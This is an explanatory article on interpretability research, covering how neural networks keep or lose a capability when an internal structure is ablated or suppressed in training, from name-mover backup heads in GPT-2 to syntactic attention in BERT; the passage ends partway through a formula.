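# Alternative mechanisms in neural networks when a usual internal structure is suppressed

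## What suppressing a structure means, and how a capability can survive it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. Although nobody specifies how the network should do its task, researchers often find recognisable patterns inside a trained network, such as a unit that is active mainly for pictures of one kind of animal, or one that links each verb to its object. Here, a *structure* is an identifiable internal pattern of this kind. A *capability* is something the network can do, measured by its performance on a stated test, and a *mechanism* is the computation inside the network that produces the capability.

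A structure found in a capable network may not be what makes it capable. Researchers test this by suppressing the structure, either removing it from a trained network or hindering it during training, and then testing the capability again. Sometimes the network fails and sometimes it passes, and both results need further explanation.

### Transformers, checkpoints and seeds

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update for every vector and adds it to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream itself does no processing,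 but whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless a layer in between cancels it. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes attention weights over the earlier tokens (in some models over the later ones too) and copies over a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted positions. A layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and their outputs are added together, so an experimenter can remove one without changing the others in that layer. The other main component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, works on each position separately.

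The induction head is a much-studied kind of attention head. If a text contains the name "Vera Lindqvist" and "Vera" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Vera" and raises the score of "Lindqvist". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that has tagged each token with the token before it. This is why Elhage and colleagues, studying attention-only models, found induction heads only in those with at least two layers.

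A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and a series of checkpoints shows when a structure or a capability appears. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. Runs that differ only in their seed repeat the same experiment but give different results. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, with 154 checkpoints per run. Final accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two outlying runs at the largest size, but the models agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because nothing was suppressed in these runs, a gap between one suppressed run and one ordinary run may be due only to the difference in seeds.

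### Removing a part, or hindering it during training

Ablation removes or replaces a component's output in a trained network without changing the weights. Researchers measure its effect by how much the network's performance drops. Later layers still need an input, so the experimenter has to supply a substitute, commonly zero, the component's average output, or its output on a different input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero for its main experiments, but notes that there is no reason to think zero is a neutral value for the model.

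The value substituted for a component's output can itself disrupt the network. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of the information the component carried about the input, from spoofing, in which the substitute feeds misleading information to the rest of the network. They propose using whichever constant leaves the loss lowest, which minimizes spoofing. They tested this on a task in which the small language model GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right one of two names. For the median component, the measured importance was 11.1% of that found by replacing the output with zero, so most of the apparent importance under that method was damage done by the zero.

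Training-time suppression hinders a structure while the weights are still changing, so the network can adapt. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) points out that ablation tests only whether a finished network needs a component, not whether the network needed it in order to learn. Experimenters can test the latter in several ways.

Researchers can suppress a structure by adding a penalty to the training loss, which becomes L + λS. Here L is the original loss, S measures how much of the structure is present, and the coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, S is the sum of the attention between grammatically related words. The structure can still form if it lowers L by more than it raises λS.

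A clamp is stricter because it fixes chosen activations, the values that components output, throughout training. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) switched off all but one of the eight heads in a layer from the first training step, so the others could not come back, however much they would have reduced the loss.

Another option is to change the training signal through the data, the objective, or the gradient (the direction of weight change that lowers the loss fastest). In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) used recorded training runs to find the main directions in which many weights move together, then suppressed the leading ones during training. This lowered accuracy on unseen examples of an induction task, while matched control interventions did not.

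Researchers can also change the architecture so that the network has no place for the structure. For instance, a transformer with a single attention layer cannot form the two-step circuit that an induction head relies on. Removing a layer or applying a clamp rules out one location, though an equivalent could perhaps form elsewhere. A penalty discourages the structure without ruling out any location.

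### An example with two inputs

The difference between these interventions shows up in a model small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs and two weights, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The target y is equal to x₁. The loss is the mean squared error, which works out as

E = (1 − w₁)² − 1.6(1 − w₁)w₂ + w₂²

Ordinary training arrives at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the model uses only x₁ and has error 0. In this example, the structure is the weight on x₁, and the capability is accurate prediction of y. For comparison, a model that always outputs 0 has error 1.

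Ablation sets w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0. The model now outputs 0 for every input and its error is 1, so the capability is gone.

Retraining without x₁ changes the error to 1 − 1.6w₂ + w₂², which reaches its minimum of 0.36 at w₂ = 0.8. The second input was also available while x₁ was present, but using it then would not have lowered the error.

For the penalty, training minimises E + λw₁². Whatever value w₁ takes, the best w₂ to go with it is 0.8(1 − w₁). Substituting that leaves 0.36(1 − w₁)² + λw₁², which is lowest at

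w₁ = 0.36 / (0.36 + λ)

With λ = 0.36, this gives w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.4 and an error of 0.09. Making λ nine times as large lowers w₁ to 0.1, but no finite λ brings it to 0.

| Intervention | w₁ | w₂ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation of w₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Retraining without x₁ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Penalty, λ = 3.24 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
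| Penalty, λ = 0.36, then ablation of w₁ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

Ablating x₁ raises the squared error by 1, while retraining without it raises the error by only 0.36. Both figures are correct because ablation measures how much this trained model relies on x₁, and retraining measures how much a model needs x₁ when it can learn from x₂. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove a general version for linear regression. Dropping an input and refitting raises the squared error by the square of the input's weight times the part of its variance that the other inputs cannot predict, which here is 0.36. Shuffling the input's values in a fixed model raises it by twice the squared weight times the whole variance, which here is 2. Shuffling, the simplest form of spoofing, does more damage than setting w₁ to 0 because it gives the model wrong values instead of none.

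The same gap appears in full-sized networks. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant value. An image classifier that scored 76.68% on the clean pictures fell to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on the degraded pictures reached 63.53%. That experiment removed inputs, but Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, got a similar result by removing components. Tian's networks label every position in a simulated genome, and some of their blocks let the network use information from further along the sequence. Cutting those blocks out of a trained network lowered accuracy by 0.3511, while training a network without them from the start lowered it by 0.0423.

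The model retrained on x₂ is also less accurate, by an amount that depends on the test data. Its error is 0.36 if the two inputs keep their correlation, but 1.64 if they are unrelated, which is worse than always outputting 0. The original model would be perfect in both cases. Suppression can thus make a model rely on something less dependable. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) works through a case with two correlated inputs that are both spurious, meaning that they correlate with the answer in the training data but aren't part of the real task. Removing one raised the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1.

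The penalised model still relies more on x₁ than on x₂. Ablating w₁ raises its error from 0.09 to 0.52, while ablating w₂ raises it only to 0.25. Its low error before ablation and its halved weight on x₁ could be misread as evidence that x₂ has taken over.

### Four explanations of a kept capability

Whether a capability counts as kept depends on the error threshold. For example, an error of 0.36 passes if the threshold is 0.5 but fails if it is 0.1. A pass has four possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

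The capability may never have depended on the structure (*no dependence*). Training can produce patterns that don't improve performance. Chen and colleagues call these spandrels, a term from evolutionary biology for traits that arise as side effects of something else, as the human chin may have. Suppressing a spandrel doesn't reduce performance, so the network needs no alternative mechanism.

With *incomplete suppression*, the structure persists in a weaker form, or in a place or form that the measurement misses. The weight of 0.5 in the penalised model is an example of the weaker form. A hidden structure is harder to detect. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) looks for one in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This one compresses sixteen features into four numbers. After training the network to suppress one feature, the experimenters try to recover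 it using 4,096 fresh inputs. They count both correct detections and false alarms, because a detector that always fires would find the feature every time it was present.

A *backup component* contributes little in the intact network and more once another component is removed. This can happen in a trained network without further learning, and it is one source of self-repair, the partial preservation of behaviour after an ablation. Singh and colleagues trained a small transformer in which several heads of one layer became induction heads. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the weaker heads together could perform the task almost as well. Removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference, so an experimenter who ablated only those heads, one at a time, would have concluded that they did nothing.

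The remaining possibility is a *new route*, a mechanism that appears in suppressed runs and is not found in ordinary ones. The weight of 0.8 on x₂ is an example. A new route has to be learned, so an ablation with fixed weights cannot produce one. Identifying one requires examining the inside of both sets of networks, because a good score after retraining does not establish that the mechanism is new. For instance, the networks in Tian's study contain normalization layers, which rescale values by their average and spread. When a layer computes those statistics along the whole sequence, every position receives a summary of distant ones. The networks trained without the long-range blocks relied on that summary, but the complete networks could have used it too.

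Performance alone is not enough to tell which of these four occurred. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method. If accuracy holds up after they remove part of the input, either that part was uninformative or the same information was present elsewhere.

### Four explanations of a lost capability

When a network fails without a structure, people usually want to conclude that the structure is *necessary*, meaning that no mechanism can produce the capability without it. In the two-input example, this would be true if x₂ were unrelated to x₁, since no amount of retraining would then bring the error below 1. A claim of necessity covers every alternative, including those nobody has tried, so an experiment can normally support only a narrower claim about one kind of network trained in one way.

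The alternative may have needed more training. Singh and colleagues trained with only one of the eight second-layer heads active at a time. Each head learned the task to near-perfect accuracy on its own, but later than all eight did together. If they had stopped the single-head runs early, the results would have looked like evidence that a network needs several induction heads.

Or the network may be *unsuitable*, too small or wrongly built to learn an alternative that a different network could learn. Tian shows that a single design detail can matter a great deal. At one level of difficulty, training without the long-range blocks lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 0.05 when statistics were computed along the sequence, but by 0.37 when they were computed separately at each position. The task, the removed blocks and the rest of the design were the same. A researcher who had tested only the second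 version might have concluded that long-range blocks were indispensable.

Finally, an intervention can cause *collateral damage*, harming something other than its target. Spoofing is one form of this. Another is intervening on too many components. Singh and colleagues forced first-layer heads to always attend to the previous token, a useful pattern for this task. Forcing some of the heads barely changed how the network learned, but forcing all of them slowed learning severely, probably because some of those heads normally help with a different step, copying the answer. Chen and colleagues describe a subtler form, in which a vestigial structure, useful early in training but not later, can be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it breaks the network. Distinguishing such damage from real dependence requires controls, such as an equally large intervention on something else.

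## Ablated attention heads in trained language models

Researchers expect a network to compensate for a missing structure largely because of experiments that ablate attention heads in trained language models. The weights stay fixed in these experiments, so whatever compensates must already be in the network. Researchers disagree about whether other components take over the removed head's function or merely stop counteracting it.

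### Name movers and their backups

The best-studied case is a small language task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the repeated subject. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the paper measures success by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. Over 100,000 such sentences, this logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

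Wang and colleagues traced the answer backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured the change in the logit difference. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number) supported the right answer most. These *name movers* attend mainly to the right name and copy whatever name they attend to. Earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice and reduce the name movers' attention to it. Two further heads, the *negative name movers* 10.7 and 11.10, work against the right answer by lowering the logit of the name they attend to.

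Ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, much less than expected. When Wang and colleagues repeated their search in the ablated model, they found other heads writing the correct name to the output, and they labelled the eight strongest *backup name movers*. In the intact model, only four of these heads behaved much like name movers. Of the others, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first mention of the subject, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

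Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, which favours networks that still work when any one part is missing.

The backup heads also made it harder to describe how the model does the task. Wang and colleagues had identified a circuit, a set of 26 heads that together account for most of the model's performance on the task, and checked whether it responded like the full model when they removed the same heads from both. Random removals produced small discrepancies, but a search for the worst removals found discrepancies of up to 3.09, most of the original logit difference. The model therefore had redundancy that the circuit did not capture, even though the circuit included backup heads.

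### Whole layers in a model trained without dropout

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a general explanation for compensation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with what it had produced on other prompts.

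One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with every other layer's output held fixed. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

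When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in a language model, two changes in later layers partly compensated for the loss. In the examples they show, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, a response they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which lower the logit of the preferred answer in the intact model (a behaviour they call erasure), also lowered it less. For ablations at middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logits. Attention supplied more of the compensation after early ablations, but by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from reduced erasure.

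It is unclear why training would produce this robustness, since nobody ablates layers in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks a component, a kind of natural dropout, but they did not test the idea.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed very large components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured single heads on ordinary text. Their definition is

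self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Ablation takes its direct effect to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative result for a helpful head means that later components did worse without it.

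Rushing and Nanda measured repair after ablating each head in Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, over a million tokens of its training text. Many heads showed repair, as did heads in other model families. The repair was partial on average, so ablating a repaired head still lowered the correct logit somewhat. For the same head, repair ranged from almost none on some tokens to more than the head's whole direct effect on others, where removing the head improved the prediction. One head in a smaller Pythia model had a substantial direct effect, but that effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablating the head.

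Part of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Before a transformer computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a scale S that grows with the stream's overall size. An ablation usually shrinks the stream, because a head's output tends to point the same way as the rest. The new scale S′ is then smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no later head or MLP layer responds, the change in the logit is

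Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the correct logit is 10, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because it depends on capping extreme values. The effect can be especially strong when the experimenter replaces the head's output with zeros, which is another reason to doubt that zero is a neutral replacement.

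Late MLP neurons (single units in an MLP layer) also contribute to repair, through the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had seen in whole layers. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for much of it. In the language model Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differed from prompt to prompt. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest.

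Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. They suggested that some of it could be expected if many layers refine a running guess and a head does a job only when no earlier head has done it, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. The backup name movers fit this hypothesis, since they also move names in other kinds of text, and they begin doing so on this task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Induction heads and the heads that attend to the previous token fit less well, since Rushing and Nanda had the impression that these are not repaired, though they did not test this systematically.

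### Less opposition or more help

When the name movers are missing, later components raise the right answer's score both by opposing it less and by supporting it more. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what head 10.7, a negative name mover, does in ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it counteracts a tendency to repeat "love". This behaviour, copy suppression, accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

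In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", and the negative heads respond by suppressing that prediction. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair by later heads to the two negative heads. Backup heads instead raise the logit of the name they attend to, and they attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it more.

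In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) divided repair in a similar way in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family. Removing ten of the heads that retrieve the right name caused 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced copy suppression accounted for 0.32 logits, the combined response of all other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and normalization for the rest. The 0.51 is a net figure that would also include any reduction in erasure by MLP neurons, so it does not measure backup heads alone.

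Recovery from ablation differed between small and large Pythia models, which limits how far results from small models should be generalised. In each of six models, heads that contributed 0.5 logits were removed. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits and ended slightly above its original score. The largest, with 12 billion, still had a loss of about 0.38 logits. One reason is that the small model had far more suppression to release. Before the removal, its copy-suppression heads cancelled about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the large model.

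Some heads in the 12-billion-parameter model still helped. In a related test with a somewhat larger removal, Gupta and colleagues held the responding heads at their intact outputs, and the damage grew by about 0.30 logits. Yet the net response of the model's attention heads was only 0.07. Opposing changes in other heads may have cancelled most of the help, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

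### Searching for components that matter only after a removal

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by checking what they had missed, since ablating heads one at a time can overlook them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the discovery into a method. The researcher names a primary set S, such as the three name movers. The method then ablates each remaining head u twice, once with S in place and once with S removed, and scores it by the growth in its effect:

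score(u) = effect of ablating u when S is absent − effect of ablating u when S is present

The effect is the variance of the resulting logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the model's original probabilities and averaged over inputs. It therefore covers the whole output and can be computed without knowing the right answer. A head whose effect rises from 0.02 to 0.30 scores 0.28. A head whose effect is the same in both conditions scores 0, whether it is important or never matters.

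Gong and colleagues prove that the second ablation can be necessary. They construct a case in which a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation and gradient, and ablating either one alone has no effect. Removing S distinguishes the two components, which no score computed from those three quantities can do.

Gong and colleagues tested Conditional Co-Ablation on the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 Small. The probability that it ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model and 0.5 for guessing. To check that the result depended specifically on removing the name movers, they also removed other trios of heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth. The probability fell to about 0.40.

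Removing the name mover heads raised the direct contribution of the documented backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68 and lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers while freezing the backups at their intact outputs, so that the backups could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that their own method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90.

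They next asked whether those eight heads would compensate for the missing name movers in the circuit. Their measure of *incompleteness* is the difference between the damage that removing the name movers does to the full model and the damage it does to the circuit alone.

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Primary circuit | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 |
| With documented backups | 0.30 |
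| With the eight heads found by Conditional Co-Ablation | 0.24 |
| With the eight heads most important after the removal | 0.18 |

The last row shows a simpler control that ignores how much each head mattered beforehand. It has the lowest incompleteness, so low incompleteness alone is weak evidence that a method has found the backups. Gong and colleagues point out that removing the control's heads reproduces the effect of removing the documented backups less closely than removing their own selection does. The logit difference was off by 0.99 for their selection, 1.71 for the control and 1.24 for eight random heads. Their method's advantage over chance is therefore modest on this measure, though it is clearer for the full output distribution.

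The evidence is weaker outside this one circuit. The scores correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In all eight other language models, the selected heads completed an induction circuit better than random heads did, and in five they also did better than the model's own next-strongest induction heads.

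### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair recruits no additional components. In their account, later components respond to an earlier one's signal in the same fixed proportion before and after ablation, which only changes the signal. A single deletion gives only one data point, which cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion, so they varied the signal gradually.

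Their main task was to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the verdict, which they call the core. If a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, they set it to

(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

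Here λ is the strength of the signal, not the penalty coefficient in a training loss. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 its value is midway between its values for the two statements, so it carries no information about which is true. At λ = −1 it has the value it would have for the partner statement, so it signals the wrong verdict.

A conventional ablation also applies a dose, but the experimenter does not choose its size. Suppose a core neuron has activation 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which is past full reversal, and +1.5 on the false one, which makes the signal stronger than normal. With activations of 5 and 4, the doses would be −9 and +9. Some of the noise in earlier measurements could come from such differences.

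At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit r contributed to the right verdict. They swapped the unit's activation for its value on the partner statement, with the core at the corresponding dose there, and recorded how much of the verdict's margin disappeared. The contribution is positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Their law is

E(λ) = own + γλ

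The term *own* is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, and one with a positive slope is a *relay*, which passes on the core's signal.

For true statements, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B has own = −0.33 and γ = −0.73. Its fitted contribution is −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at dose 0 and +0.40 at dose −1. The neuron already pushes against the verdict in the intact model, and this effect shrinks when the core's signal is removed. Someone who had only removed the signal would see the contribution rise by 0.73 and might wrongly conclude that the neuron was compensating for the loss.

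Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units that the core can influence, chosen because their outputs related to truth or falsity. They call each unit a direction because it writes to the residual stream along a fixed direction. They counted a unit as following the law if its slope was reliably different from zero, and 68 met this criterion, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Because the units were selected for their outputs, these proportions are weak evidence about networks in general. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, so the slopes could be partly predicted from the weights.

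The evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker. A line fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 was typically off by 9% of a unit's range on later measurements at ½ and −½. A quadratic curve through the same three points predicted those measurements considerably better. The response is smooth and roughly linear between doses of 1 and −1, and it levels off beyond −1. Each fitted point is an average over many statements, so even units that switched on abruptly, at a different dose for each statement, could produce a fairly smooth curve.

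They repeated the experiment on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the documented circuit followed the law, all as counterweights: the negative head 10.7, the remaining name mover 10.0 and five backup heads. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the steepest backup head. Two other backup heads barely responded. The tenth head, the negative head 11.10, had a curved response that straightened when 10.7 was added to the core, which suggests that the core had affected 11.10 largely through 10.7.

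### Recruitment or release

The counterweight account better explains copy-suppression heads and erasure neurons. They work against the answer in the intact model and do so less when the signal weakens. No other component takes over the work of the ablated component. The account also explains why the size and even the direction of self-repair can vary between prompts under the same ablation.

A head can be both a counterweight and a backup, because the definition of a counterweight concerns only the slope, γ. A head with own = 0.20 and γ = −0.13 contributes 0.07 in the intact model, 0.20 when the core carries no signal and 0.33 when the signal is reversed. It supports the right answer in all three cases and supports it more as the core fails, as a backup does. The documented backup heads in GPT-2 Small look like this as a group. Gong and colleagues found that the heads' joint direct contribution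 was already positive before the ablation and then tripled.

Ahmad and colleagues add that the response in these heads is graded, and they found no sign of an emergency mechanism that starts only after damage. Gong and colleagues also saw a graded response when they removed the name movers one after another. Their freezing test cannot distinguish between the accounts, because holding a suppressing head at its intact output would maintain its suppression and so also lower the score. The attention patterns that McDougall and colleagues describe are more informative, since they show some heads suppressing the name less and others copying it more.

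If a backup head copies the right name, the network has a second way to produce the answer. If instead a head that normally suppresses the answer does so less, other components must still produce the answer, and the weaker suppression only lets more of their contribution reach the output.

### What self-repair implies for a network that can still learn

If backup heads already copy the right name after an ablation, further training can strengthen this self-repair instead of building a copying mechanism from nothing. A little evidence suggests that training changes the capacity for self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of name mover 9.9 grew steadily during fine-tuning on the indirect-object task, until its behaviour changed abruptly. The paper suggests that an increase in backup heads caused the growth, but the experiment did not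 confirm this. The name mover was present throughout the fine-tuning, so this was not a case of a network learning to replace it.

A network with weak self-repair, however, may still be able to learn a substitute. The two-input model had no self-repair, yet retraining recovered most of its accuracy. The finding that larger Pythia models repair less likewise covers only how their existing components respond immediately after ablation. A model with more components may have more to build a replacement from. Experiments that retrain language models after removing a feature directly test whether they can learn a substitute.

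If a structure is suppressed from the first training step, the components that repair a finished model may never form. A copy-suppression head is useful when other heads copy too strongly. Gupta and colleagues followed four Pythia models through training and found that suppression broadly rose and fell with the tendency of middle layers to favour the right name too strongly. They observed checkpoints without intervening, so the link may not be causal. If it is, a model trained without the heads that copy too strongly would be unlikely to develop heads that suppress them, and without those, a release of suppression could not preserve its capability. Backup name movers might still form, since copying names is useful in itself, but the known ones developed in a model that also had name movers.

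## Syntactic attention suppressed in BERT

Chen and colleagues (2023; conference version 2024) suppressed attention between grammatically related words in BERT, a transformer language model, by penalising it throughout training instead of ablating it afterwards. After 300,000 training steps, networks trained this way did almost as well as ordinary ones on a general test of language understanding, but much worse on a test of grammar.

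In BERT's masked-word training, a program hides 15% of the tokens in a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every possible token for each gap. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, so a loss of 1.55 corresponds to a typical probability of about 21%. BERT's heads can attend in both directions, so it uses the words on both sides of a gap, whereas GPT models read only earlier tokens. The version in this study has 12 layers of 12 heads each and was trained on books and English Wikipedia.

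### Attention heads that follow grammar

A dependency parse, a standard description of a sentence's grammar, links every word except one to a parent word. In "The bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests", the direct object, is "builds". Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that some attention heads in BERT track particular types of link. In one head, direct objects attended most strongly to their verbs 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% accuracy for always picking the word two places back. Another head linked words such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for always picking the next word.

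No single head tracked syntax as a whole. The best one found 34.5% of all syntactic links, not far above the 26.3% from always choosing the next word. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and Bordia, 2019) also found heads that tracked particular types of link, but none that tracked syntax as a whole.

Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure, or SAS. They measure it with the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the share of grammatical links that a simple rule recovers from the attention weights. For each head, the rule takes a word's parent to be whichever other word shares the strongest attention with it, in either direction. For each type of link, it keeps only the most accurate head. Suppose the best head for links between determiners and nouns finds 54 of a text's 60, and the best head for links between objects and verbs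 finds 20 of its 40. The UAS is then 74/100, or 0.74. Ordinary BERT networks score around 0.4. The rule misses a link that comes second in a head's attention, or one that the network traces in two steps through a third word.

### The tests of grammar and language understanding

The grammar test is *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model is right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, scored 61.2%. GPT-2 scored 81.5% and individual people 88.6%.

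BERT does not directly produce a probability for a whole sentence. Chen and colleagues therefore hid one token at a time and added up the logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave to the hidden tokens:

PLL(x) = Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | all the other tokens)

They counted the network as correct if this sum, the pseudo-log-likelihood, favoured the grammatical sentence. The test involves no further training.

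GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether one follows from another, or whether a film review is positive. Before each task, the network trains on labelled examples for that task, here for three passes through the data. Warstadt and colleagues point out that such training changes a model heavily, so a GLUE score may not reflect what the model knew beforehand. A suppressed network can therefore learn more before GLUE, but not before BLiMP. The standard GLUE training also has no penalty on attention, so the network can rebuild some of what the penalty had suppressed.

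### SAS appears before grammatical ability

Without any suppression, BERT's loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS shot up at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and soon afterwards the BLiMP score began to climb sharply. Chen and colleagues call the two moments the *structure onset* and the *capabilities onset*. To locate an onset on a curve f, they look for the time t at which the slope increases most, comparing equal intervals Δ before and after:

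[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The same order appeared with all three seeds. The average attention on the correct parent and the relative probability of the grammatical sentence also rose abruptly, so the order did not depend on scoring answers as either right or wrong. Performance on most GLUE tasks also improved at the structure onset.

They also checked the MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 BERT networks trained with different seeds. Five of these have intermediate checkpoints, and UAS and BLiMP rose within the first 20,000 steps in all five. The checkpoints are too far apart to establish which rose first.

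Even so, SAS could have been a spandrel, or one of the vestigial structures that Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the study, described in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025). To test this, she and her co-authors stopped SAS from forming.

### The penalty on attention

The penalised loss is

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(i, j)

L_MLM is the ordinary masked-word loss. The sum covers every pair of words i and j in which j depends on i, and γ measures the attention between them:

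γ(i, j) = max αᵢⱼ + max αⱼᵢ

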